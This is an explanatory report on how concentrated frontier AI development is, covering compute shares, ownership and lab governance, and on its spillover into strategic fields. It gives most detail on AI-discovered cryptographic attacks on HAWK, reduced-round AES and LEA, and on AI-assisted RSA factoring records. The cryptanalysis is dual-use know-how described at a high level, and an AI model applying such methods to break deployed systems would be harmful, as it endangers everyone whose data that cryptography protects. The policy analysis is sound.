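# The concentration of frontier AI development and its spillover into other strategic technologies

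## What frontier AI, dual-use technology and spillover mean

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Quantum computing was already a reason to move. The new reason was that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The government saw no immediate and widespread threat, and the NSA did not claim that anyone had broken the methods it told operators to remove (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

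Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, and a group of Chinese labs develop the leading models. The newest can solve mathematical problems that no one had solved before, and the NSA and two other agencies traced the implications for encryption to that ability. The developers' models, staff, money and computing infrastructure have now spread into cryptography, cyber operations, biology, chips, quantum computing, space, energy and defence. Spillover is the movement of capability, people, money or infrastructure from frontier AI development into another technology. It matters mostly because some of what moves can do serious harm, and someone ends up controlling it.

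### Frontier labs and what they need

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains frontier AI models. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, covers the five developers with the most compute (computing capacity for developing and running models) in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch also counts developers with fewer resources whose models compete worldwide, including leading Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. Of the five American labs, only OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to businesses that earn most of their revenue from advertising, and SpaceXAI was a separate company, xAI, until the rocket and satellite maker SpaceX acquired it.

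Lawmakers need a more precise definition of frontier AI than "the best at the moment". *California SB 53* (2025), an AI transparency law reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At that rate, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips would need about twelve days. Training takes longer in practice because chips seldom run at their peak.

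A fixed threshold for training compute becomes outdated as the frontier moves, and an efficient developer may reach the frontier with less. California's legislature seems to have expected this, since it told a state department to reconsider the definitions every year. The looser definition works better for spillover, because if a model finds a flaw in a cipher, it hardly matters how many operations went into training it.

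A lab needs compute, skilled people, money and data, and compute takes most of the budget. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, about 70% of it on compute. By Epoch AI's breakdown, the Chinese lab MiniMax spent 57% of its budget on compute and 15% on staff over the first three quarters of that year, while Z.ai spent 62% and 23% over the first half. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue, MiniMax about six times and Z.ai more than eleven times, so a lab depends on outside investors or a rich parent company. The sums also keep growing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, roughly what it spent on everything in 2025.

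Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore equal about 2.3 million H100s. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later.

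Developers that use that much compute don't necessarily own it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Most of these providers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, and Google also competes with Anthropic.

People cost less than compute but are harder to get. When Meta turned to frontier AI in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup and offered enormous pay to researchers he wanted to hire.

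Data matters for spillover because it shapes what models are good at. Developers train their models heavily on code, and training favours skills whose results are easy to check, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Software and mathematical proofs can be checked quickly, while a biology experiment can take weeks and still leave the question open. The emphasis on code and checkable results is probably a large part of why frontier models have moved so quickly into computer security and cryptography.

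### Dual-use and strategic technology

A dual-use technology can be used for both civilian and military or otherwise harmful purposes. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank CFG, uses a narrower definition that covers only civilian and military uses, taken from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. Other rules define the term more broadly. US policy on pathogen research, for example, applies it to work that might damage public health, crops or the environment, even without military involvement.

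A strategic technology is one that governments treat as important to national security or economic power, such as cryptography, advanced chips or launch vehicles. It need not involve weapons. In December 2025 the US Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI and xAI, for its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The department tied the agreements to a national plan that aims, among other things, to reduce dependence on foreign adversaries, as insideHPC reported in *Genesis Mission* (2025).

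Governments usually restrict dual-use goods through export controls. They publish a list of items, and anyone who wants to supply one to a foreign person or country needs a licence. This system suits centrifuges for enriching uranium well. They have few other uses, engineers can specify them precisely, they have to be physically shipped, and a buyer who needs a thousand has to obtain all thousand. Much the same is true of missile parts.

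A general-purpose model meets almost none of those conditions. Control lists cover some software, but CFG points out that Wassenaar and the EU's export regulation cover software specifically for weapons and exclude software generally available to the public. Frontier models aren't built specifically for weapons. An open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it, also looks very much like software available to the public.

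Officials would also struggle to write the specification, because even the developer does not know everything a model can do, and some abilities become known only after testing has finished. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and a user abroad may not need a copy, since they can often send a question to a data centre and read the reply.

There is a further difficulty, which is that the danger depends on the user. CSIS pictures a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which some particular harm becomes feasible, and the rungs are what it takes to get there: expertise, money, materials, facilities, access. A state weapons programme starts near the top and a novice near the bottom, and the model adds whichever rungs consist of information, code or planning. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol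 for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, though, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself. (The models in that trial dated from mid-2025 and are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.)

The old control lists probably keep much of their value where the final steps toward a capability require physical equipment. A model can explain uranium enrichment, but the person asking still needs centrifuges, and controls can still restrict access to them. In cyber operations and cryptography, nearly every step is digital, and a capable model may supply most of what is needed.

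One alternative is to control the chips, which are physical and easier to trace than data, algorithms or models. CFG thought this more practical but still a poor fit. Some universities hold 100 to 300 H100s for ordinary research. The concern is very large clusters and how people use them, and licensing individual shipments does not reveal either. Chip controls also affect the training of future models more than the use of existing ones, because running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it.

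### The four routes of spillover

Spillover can travel by four routes:

- By the capability route, a model does the other field's research. The AI companies' discoveries about cryptography are an example.
- By the people route, staff move between a lab and the other field, in either direction. Anthropic was hiring a team to design AI chips in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.
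- By the money route, the same owners or investors fund both. When SpaceX bought xAI, a single company came to own rockets, satellites and a frontier lab.
- By the infrastructure route, the same chips, data centres, energy supplies or satellites serve both. AI data centres run language models and also models for biology and robotics.

A single deal can involve more than one of them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. The rent goes to xAI, which is now part of the rocket maker SpaceX.

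Who could stop spillover depends on the route it takes. A lab can hold back a model, an owner can redirect money, and a landlord can decline to renew a lease. It is much harder to stop a researcher from resigning and taking their knowledge with them.

### Spillover inside one organisation and spillover to everyone

Some spillover stays inside the organisation where it began. A lab can apply an unreleased model to problems in another field and keep both the model and the answers. An unreleased model is one that the lab uses or tests internally and has not made available to the public. The lab's executives, the staff with access to the model, and any officials they choose to inform then control both. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports, for instance, that the NSA did not specify exactly what the December discoveries were or which cryptographic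 systems they affected.

Outsiders in this position depend on voluntary or compulsory disclosure, and compulsory disclosure can be limited. California's law requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but exempts those assessments from the state's public records act.

Other spillover reaches everyone. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a researcher publishes a method of attack, nobody can withdraw it, and the exemption for publicly available software may also keep it off the control lists. The remaining option is defence. Engineers can patch software and replace encryption, and companies that make DNA to order can screen orders. The main argument for publication is that it helps defenders too, since nobody else can repair a weakness that only one lab knows about.

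Paid access falls between releasing a model's parameters and keeping the model in-house. The lab runs the model on machines it controls, sees what customers ask, and can refuse requests or cut customers off. But customers can use the model's outputs to train another model, a process called distillation. This lets a competitor acquire part of the model's capability without access to its parameters. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. A lab that offers only paid access may therefore have less exclusive control than it thinks.

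### The questions to ask of each case

Four questions bring out how cases of spillover differ.

Spillover can transfer either a finished result, such as a flaw found in a signature scheme, or the means of producing more results, such as the model that found the flaw. A lab can share a result without sharing the means of producing more.

By which route did it move? As with the Colossus lease, the answer may be more than one.

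A frontier AI lab's legal owner may not be the only one who controls it. A cloud company may run its hardware, a parent company may appoint its management, and a government may have some control of its own. A state-linked lab is one that a government owns, funds, directs or relies on for state tasks. These links give very different degrees of control, so it helps to specify which one applies.

How soon others could have a frontier capability depends partly on the capability lead, the time by which one developer's best model is ahead of another's. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That comparison presumably covers only models that Epoch could test or find scores for, so a lab's lead with an unreleased model could be longer. The estimate is also specific to cyber operations,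 where the model provides most of what an attacker needs. In biology or nuclear work, an outsider could catch up on the model in half a year and still lack the laboratory, materials and trained staff, so the time needed to acquire those is a more useful measure.

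## How concentrated frontier AI is and who controls the companies

At the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI compute. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of it. Both estimates come from Epoch AI and are reasonable, but the field looks like a tight oligopoly only when measured by ownership. Only Google and Meta are on both lists, because the other labs rent most of their chips or belong to companies outside the top five owners. Counting the companies that sell language models makes the field look even more competitive than the usage estimate does.

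### Who owns the compute and who uses it

The five owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Elsewhere, it puts the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the level is probably uncertain by several points, but both estimates show a slow rise. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google, the largest owner, holds around five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and almost four million of these come from its own TPU chips.

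Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each manufacturer has delivered, mostly from revenue. It then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch runs a Monte Carlo model, which draws each input many times from a range of plausible values, and reports the median and the range that holds 90% of the results. Epoch leaves out chips smuggled into China, treats Chinese buyers as a single group, and assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

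Chip use is harder to estimate than ownership. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts those figures into chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia hardware. For Anthropic, it relies on clues such as reported cloud bills and an internal memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, it has to guess how the parent company divides its chips between the lab, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The estimates for December 2025 come from Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the two right-hand columns are calculated from them by division.

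| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of a world stock of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | 6.2% |
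| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | 3.8% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. The table also omits the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add about a quarter to each lab's total, although the labs don't operate them.

The claim that the five labs use less than half of world compute depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the labs' combined 6.1 million is 38% of that. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share is 51%. "Less than half" is therefore the better guess, but not by a wide margin.

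Epoch has no later estimates that cover all five labs, and the figures have certainly changed. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shifts about 300,000 H100-equivalents from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. SpaceXAI plans to expand the neighbouring Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million.

### What an index of concentration shows

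Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, while a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100. Squaring gives the largest firms the most weight. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800.

If the five labs are the whole market, the index is 28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0², or about 2,200. This is above the threshold, but any five-firm market has an index of at least 2,000 (5 × 20², when all shares are equal), so counting only five labs guarantees that result. Adding two more labs of SpaceXAI's size would lower the index to about 1,680. Moving the 300,000 H100-equivalents in the Colossus lease to Anthropic, with nothing else changed, would raise the five-lab index to about 2,360.

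Against a world stock of 16 million, the same five labs contribute only 10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8², or about 325. The users of the other 62% would add to that, though Epoch doesn't fully break them down. If none of them is larger than OpenAI, the index is at most just under 1,000.

Ownership falls in between. Google's 25% share adds 625. The other four hyperscalers hold about 46%, which adds at least 529 however they divide it, so the five owners together contribute at least about 1,150.

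Which denominator to use depends on the question. The five-lab figure is the most relevant for a capability that only frontier models have. Someone who needs a model that can find new flaws in ciphers has to deal with one of a few labs, and the many chips Meta uses to select Instagram content do not give them another option. The world figure is more useful for assessing entry, since it indicates how much hardware other developers could in principle switch to frontier work. In practice, much of that hardware already earns money from advertising, image generation or open-weight models, and its owners would have to give up that income. The ownership figure is useful for identifying who could refuse to rent out computing hardware.

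None of these figures measures capability directly. A lab can waste its compute, and the leading Chinese developers compete with less of it.

### Where current growth rates would lead

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI uses these rates in what it calls a naïve illustration. In it, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute, near the top of Epoch's range of 15–20% for the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

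On these assumptions, the two labs' share would be 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five, doubling in just under two and a half years. It would pass 100% after about five years and seven months, so the assumptions must fail before then. They become less plausible well before that. Because the total includes the two labs, it could keep tripling each year only if growth in everyone else's compute slowed from 2.75-fold in the first year to about 1.3-fold in the fifth.

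Once the leading labs have absorbed most of the available chips, their growth will depend on how fast the industry can build more. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of gross world product. Even with chips getting cheaper, the labs can keep quadrupling their compute only if that spending more than doubles every year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' growth will slow, though by then they might well have a much larger share of compute than they do now.

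The evidence from 2026 mostly fits the early part of the curve. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of the year, which would be roughly another quadrupling. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing. If sustained, that quarterly rate would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

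### Why large labs tend to get larger

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the fullest account of the economics. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a comparatively low cost each time someone uses it. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on research and training, and $1 to serve each unit of work. If one sells 20 billion units and the other sells 2 billion, their average costs are $1.50 and $6 per unit, and the smaller lab will struggle to match its rival's price. A lab can also spread the fixed cost of training over many industries, because the same model can write code, check contracts and plan holidays.

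Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. As the fixed cost of a competitive model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly. But the market is growing too, and they did not know whether it would grow faster than the fixed cost. So far, revenue seems to be keeping up with costs at the leading developers. Anthropic spent far more than it earned in 2025, but Mowshowitz reports that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

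Serving customers has also turned out to cost more than the 2024 paper might suggest. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half went to running models for users. This weakens the scale argument somewhat, since a bigger customer base doesn't reduce the compute needed to serve it.

Chip supply also puts new entrants at a disadvantage. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have since become serious alternatives, but these belong to hyperscalers. Supply was tight in 2026, and hourly chip rental prices rose about 30%. The established labs have reserved capacity years ahead. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in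 Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he counts contracts other than leases. A new lab with a better training method would have to find chips in the remaining supply, and the incumbents could copy the method in the meantime.

Researchers want to work where there is enough compute to train the largest models, and with others who train them, so a new company usually has to hire from the leading companies and pay a premium.

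The case that user feedback concentrates the market is weaker. Conversations with customers give a lab more training data, which could help the leader stay ahead, as it did in web search. But Korinek and Vipra don't think such data is the main source of improvement in language models, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can even benefit if the returns to extra data diminish quickly enough. They expect inertia to matter more, since people tend to stay with the assistant they already use.

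The use of AI in AI research could outweigh all of these. A lab with better internal models than its competitors will build the next model sooner, and then the one after that. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. It widens the lead as long as progress doesn't get harder too fast, and in the extreme case one lab gets so far ahead that it dominates the market. Their evidence in 2024 was thin, mainly that AI was generating over a quarter of Google's new code. By October 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan was to have AI improve AI, and the company expected to lose to its rivals if that failed.

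The loop is the cause that deserves the most attention for spillover, because it could turn a short capability lead into a lasting one. It is also the hardest cause for outsiders to check. A rival may be running the same loop only a few months behind, and a lead grows only if the leader gains more from better models than rivals gain from copying what the leader has already shown to be possible.

### Evidence that the market is still open

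Predictions of concentration in this market have held up poorly before. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers preferred the top-ranked lab's model to the fourth-ranked lab's only about 58% of the time. xAI, one of the top four labs, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

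Later data support the same conclusion. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports 47 language model developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%.

The brief also tracks the "AI economic frontier", meaning the best performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight, including large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China. Developers typically stayed on the frontier for only a few months.

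This is good evidence that customers have choices, but weaker evidence about the most capable models. A cheap model of middling quality can be on the economic frontier if nothing better is available at its price. It would suit most customers but may be useless for breaking a signature scheme or designing a protein. There is less choice among the very best models, and the leading open-weight models are some months behind. Falling prices per unit of text can also mislead. AI agents use far more text per task, and the OECD notes that the cost of completing a task may therefore rise.

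Three cloud companies had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023, and many of the 47 developers presumably rent from them. Developers can therefore compete on models while depending on the same few suppliers. The OECD expects the structural risks, including vertical integration and selective access to the best models, to intensify.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) reaches a similar view by a different method. It compares four scenarios that vary in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. The frontier labs earn the profits their valuations assume only if models stay distinct and expensive to build, while chip and compute providers come out ahead in all four scenarios. The scenarios don't show which future is likely, but they suggest that the ownership figures may be a steadier guide to lasting power than any ranking of models.

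### Models that labs keep to themselves

The OECD's price and performance data cover models that customers can buy, which may not include a lab's best model. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 while keeping back another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers' commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that every major model spends months inside the lab before release.

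Part of the delay is safety testing, which few people would want to shorten. Labs also have a commercial motive to delay release, and it grows as models become more capable. If a model can do the work of a research engineer, selling access gives competitors the same help, so a lab may gain more by using the model to build its successor. This would reinforce the loop that Korinek and Vipra describe, because a lab can use a model to speed up its research without releasing it.

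Two pressures limit how long a lab can hold back its best model. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments needs paying customers, and they want its best product. Competition also pushes labs to release models. In 2024, OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after another lab's model had displaced its own at the top of a public ranking. The gap between internal and public models will therefore probably stay at months while several labs have similar capabilities, but it could widen if one gets well ahead.

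For dual-use capabilities, even a few months can matter. The lab is the first to learn that a model can do something dangerous, and for a while it may be the only one outside government that knows. AI Frontiers suggests using this interval as an adaptation buffer, in which security firms get early access and repair weaknesses before the model is on sale, though this requires the lab to disclose the capability.

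Not releasing a model doesn't guarantee that only the lab has access to it, because the lab must also keep it secure. In July 2025 a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Google's stated standard for Gemini 2.5 was the second of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND, the fifth of which is meant to withstand the most capable attackers. Both examples are over a year old, and labs may have improved their security since.

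Compute data cover some activity that market data miss, because Epoch's figures include the chips that labs use for research and training. These made up about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. A lab whose compute grows much faster than its sales may be using the extra compute for models that no one outside the lab has seen.

### Who can give orders

Formally, a company's management decides whether to release a model, under a board of directors. At Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the parent company's management decides, and SpaceXAI answers to SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual arrangements, in which the right to profits and the right to direct the company belong to different people.

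Both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Directors can therefore forgo profit, for instance by withholding a dangerous model. They also decide how to balance purpose and profit, so it matters who appoints them.

OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's board although it owns only a minority of the shares. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, but Microsoft has no say in appointing the board. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) values the foundation's interest at the end of 2025 at about $140 billion in shares plus $27 billion in rights to more. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, so its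 control of the company mattered far more than its grants. OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but had not decided on timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, divides power between a trust and its founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

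| Holder | Economic interest | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| Co-founders' special share | None | 50.1% on most other matters |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the founders | In proportion to shares held | 49.9% on most other matters |
| Employees' special shares | None | Certain limited matters only |
| Amazon | 14.7% | None, except where the law requires |
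| Google | 13.7% | None, except where the law requires |

In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the founders' share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares if most of the founders can't agree. It lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. The 847 million shares Anthropic put into a charitable fund are about 5% of the company, so the seven together must own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company, but they would still have 50.1% of the votes.

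Founder control of this kind is common. Nearly half of the American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The trust is unusual, and opinions differ on how strong it is. It has no expiry date and can in principle replace most of the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it, presumably through the limited matters on which employees vote. He also concludes that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, and he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

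Its membership is still relevant to dual-use technology. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on defence and foreign policy. The physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government on security. The other two members are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation. These personal connections give the government no formal control.

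Amazon and Google own almost three times as much of Anthropic as its founders do. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon's share would reach 23.8% if it converted all its loan notes. Chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the listing. In 2024 OpenAI asked its investors, including Nvidia, not to fund its rivals. By late 2026 Nvidia had committed $10 billion to Anthropic, and Microsoft had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Several suppliers therefore profit whichever lab leads, though having the same investors doesn't put the labs under shared control.

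Any power the suppliers have over the labs comes mostly from contracts. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with them (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle a competitor. OpenAI now has several other cloud providers, including Google and Amazon, and Anthropic also rents from CoreWeave and SpaceX. Either lab could now survive the loss of a small supplier, but Anthropic would find it much harder to replace Amazon or Google because few other companies have a million spare H100-equivalents to rent.

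## Cryptography: the weaknesses found by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Frontier AI affected cryptography through the capabilities of its models. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that one of its models had found on a signature scheme not yet in use. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, the NSA had issued a public warning, and several news organisations had reported that the agency wanted the labs to stop looking.

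### What public-key cryptography depends on

Two computers that already share a secret key can encrypt their messages with a symmetric cipher, usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US standards body NIST adopted in 2001. A browser and a bank that have never been in contact have no shared key. Public-key encryption solves this problem with a pair of keys. The bank publishes one of them, anyone can encrypt with it, and only the bank's private key can decrypt the result. In practice, the two computers use public-key methods to agree on a new symmetric key, then switch to a symmetric cipher because it is faster.

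Digital signatures also use a pair of keys. The bank signs with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached the real bank, and phones use them to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer.

Both methods need a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. In RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, the owner multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, and anyone who can recover the primes can work out the private key. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which now protects much of the web, relies on a different problem about points on a curve. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers trust them because many capable people have looked for a fast solution and failed, so one good idea can weaken them.

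Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. If the best known attack on a scheme takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the scheme has 128 bits of security. Halving the bits reduces the number of steps to its square root. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about ten trillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps and about 18 seconds for 2⁶⁴.

Programmers can patch a mistake in encryption software, but a flaw in the mathematics usually means longer keys or a different scheme, and everyone who uses the old one has to change. Governments were already planning such a change, because a large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Post-quantum schemes rely on other problems, many of them about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. No one has proved that these problems are hard either, and cryptographers have studied most of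 them for less time.

### The attacks on HAWK and reduced AES

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme that its designers had entered in a NIST competition for post-quantum standards. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to analyze it. Earlier researchers had proved that a particular hidden symmetry in a lattice would allow a faster attack if an attacker could find it efficiently. They had not settled whether an attacker could do this for HAWK's lattice, but Mythos found such a symmetry.

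Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to exploit it. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice. The work took about 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's customer prices.

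The attack cuts HAWK's effective key strength roughly in half. For the smallest key size, it reduces the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and Anthropic released code that runs it. The attack is still impractical against larger keys. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the attack was published, according to PostQuantum.com's September 2026 report *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

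The AES result was much further from practical use. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and Mythos's attack applies to a version with only seven. Cryptographers study such reduced versions to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. The attacker also has to get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

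The best earlier attacks stored a huge table of intermediate results, and at one stage had to try 256 guesses to find a match in it. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever guess is right, so the attacker can skip the guessing. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further improvements the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor.

Mythos at first declined to try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied. After a researcher sent a few messages urging it to look for something worth publishing, it produced the central idea in three days and the full attack in about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Mythos also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. This attack is easier to check because it needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in less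 than an hour on a desktop computer. The best previously published attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages.

Neither HAWK nor the AES variant was being used to protect data, and Anthropic disclosed the weaknesses in both in the usual way. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and some companies, and then published. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system already in use, which soon happened.

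### RSA numbers and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

People also made progress with publicly available tools. The public record for RSA Laboratories' factoring challenge, a list of large numbers to factor, had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. PostQuantum.com reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

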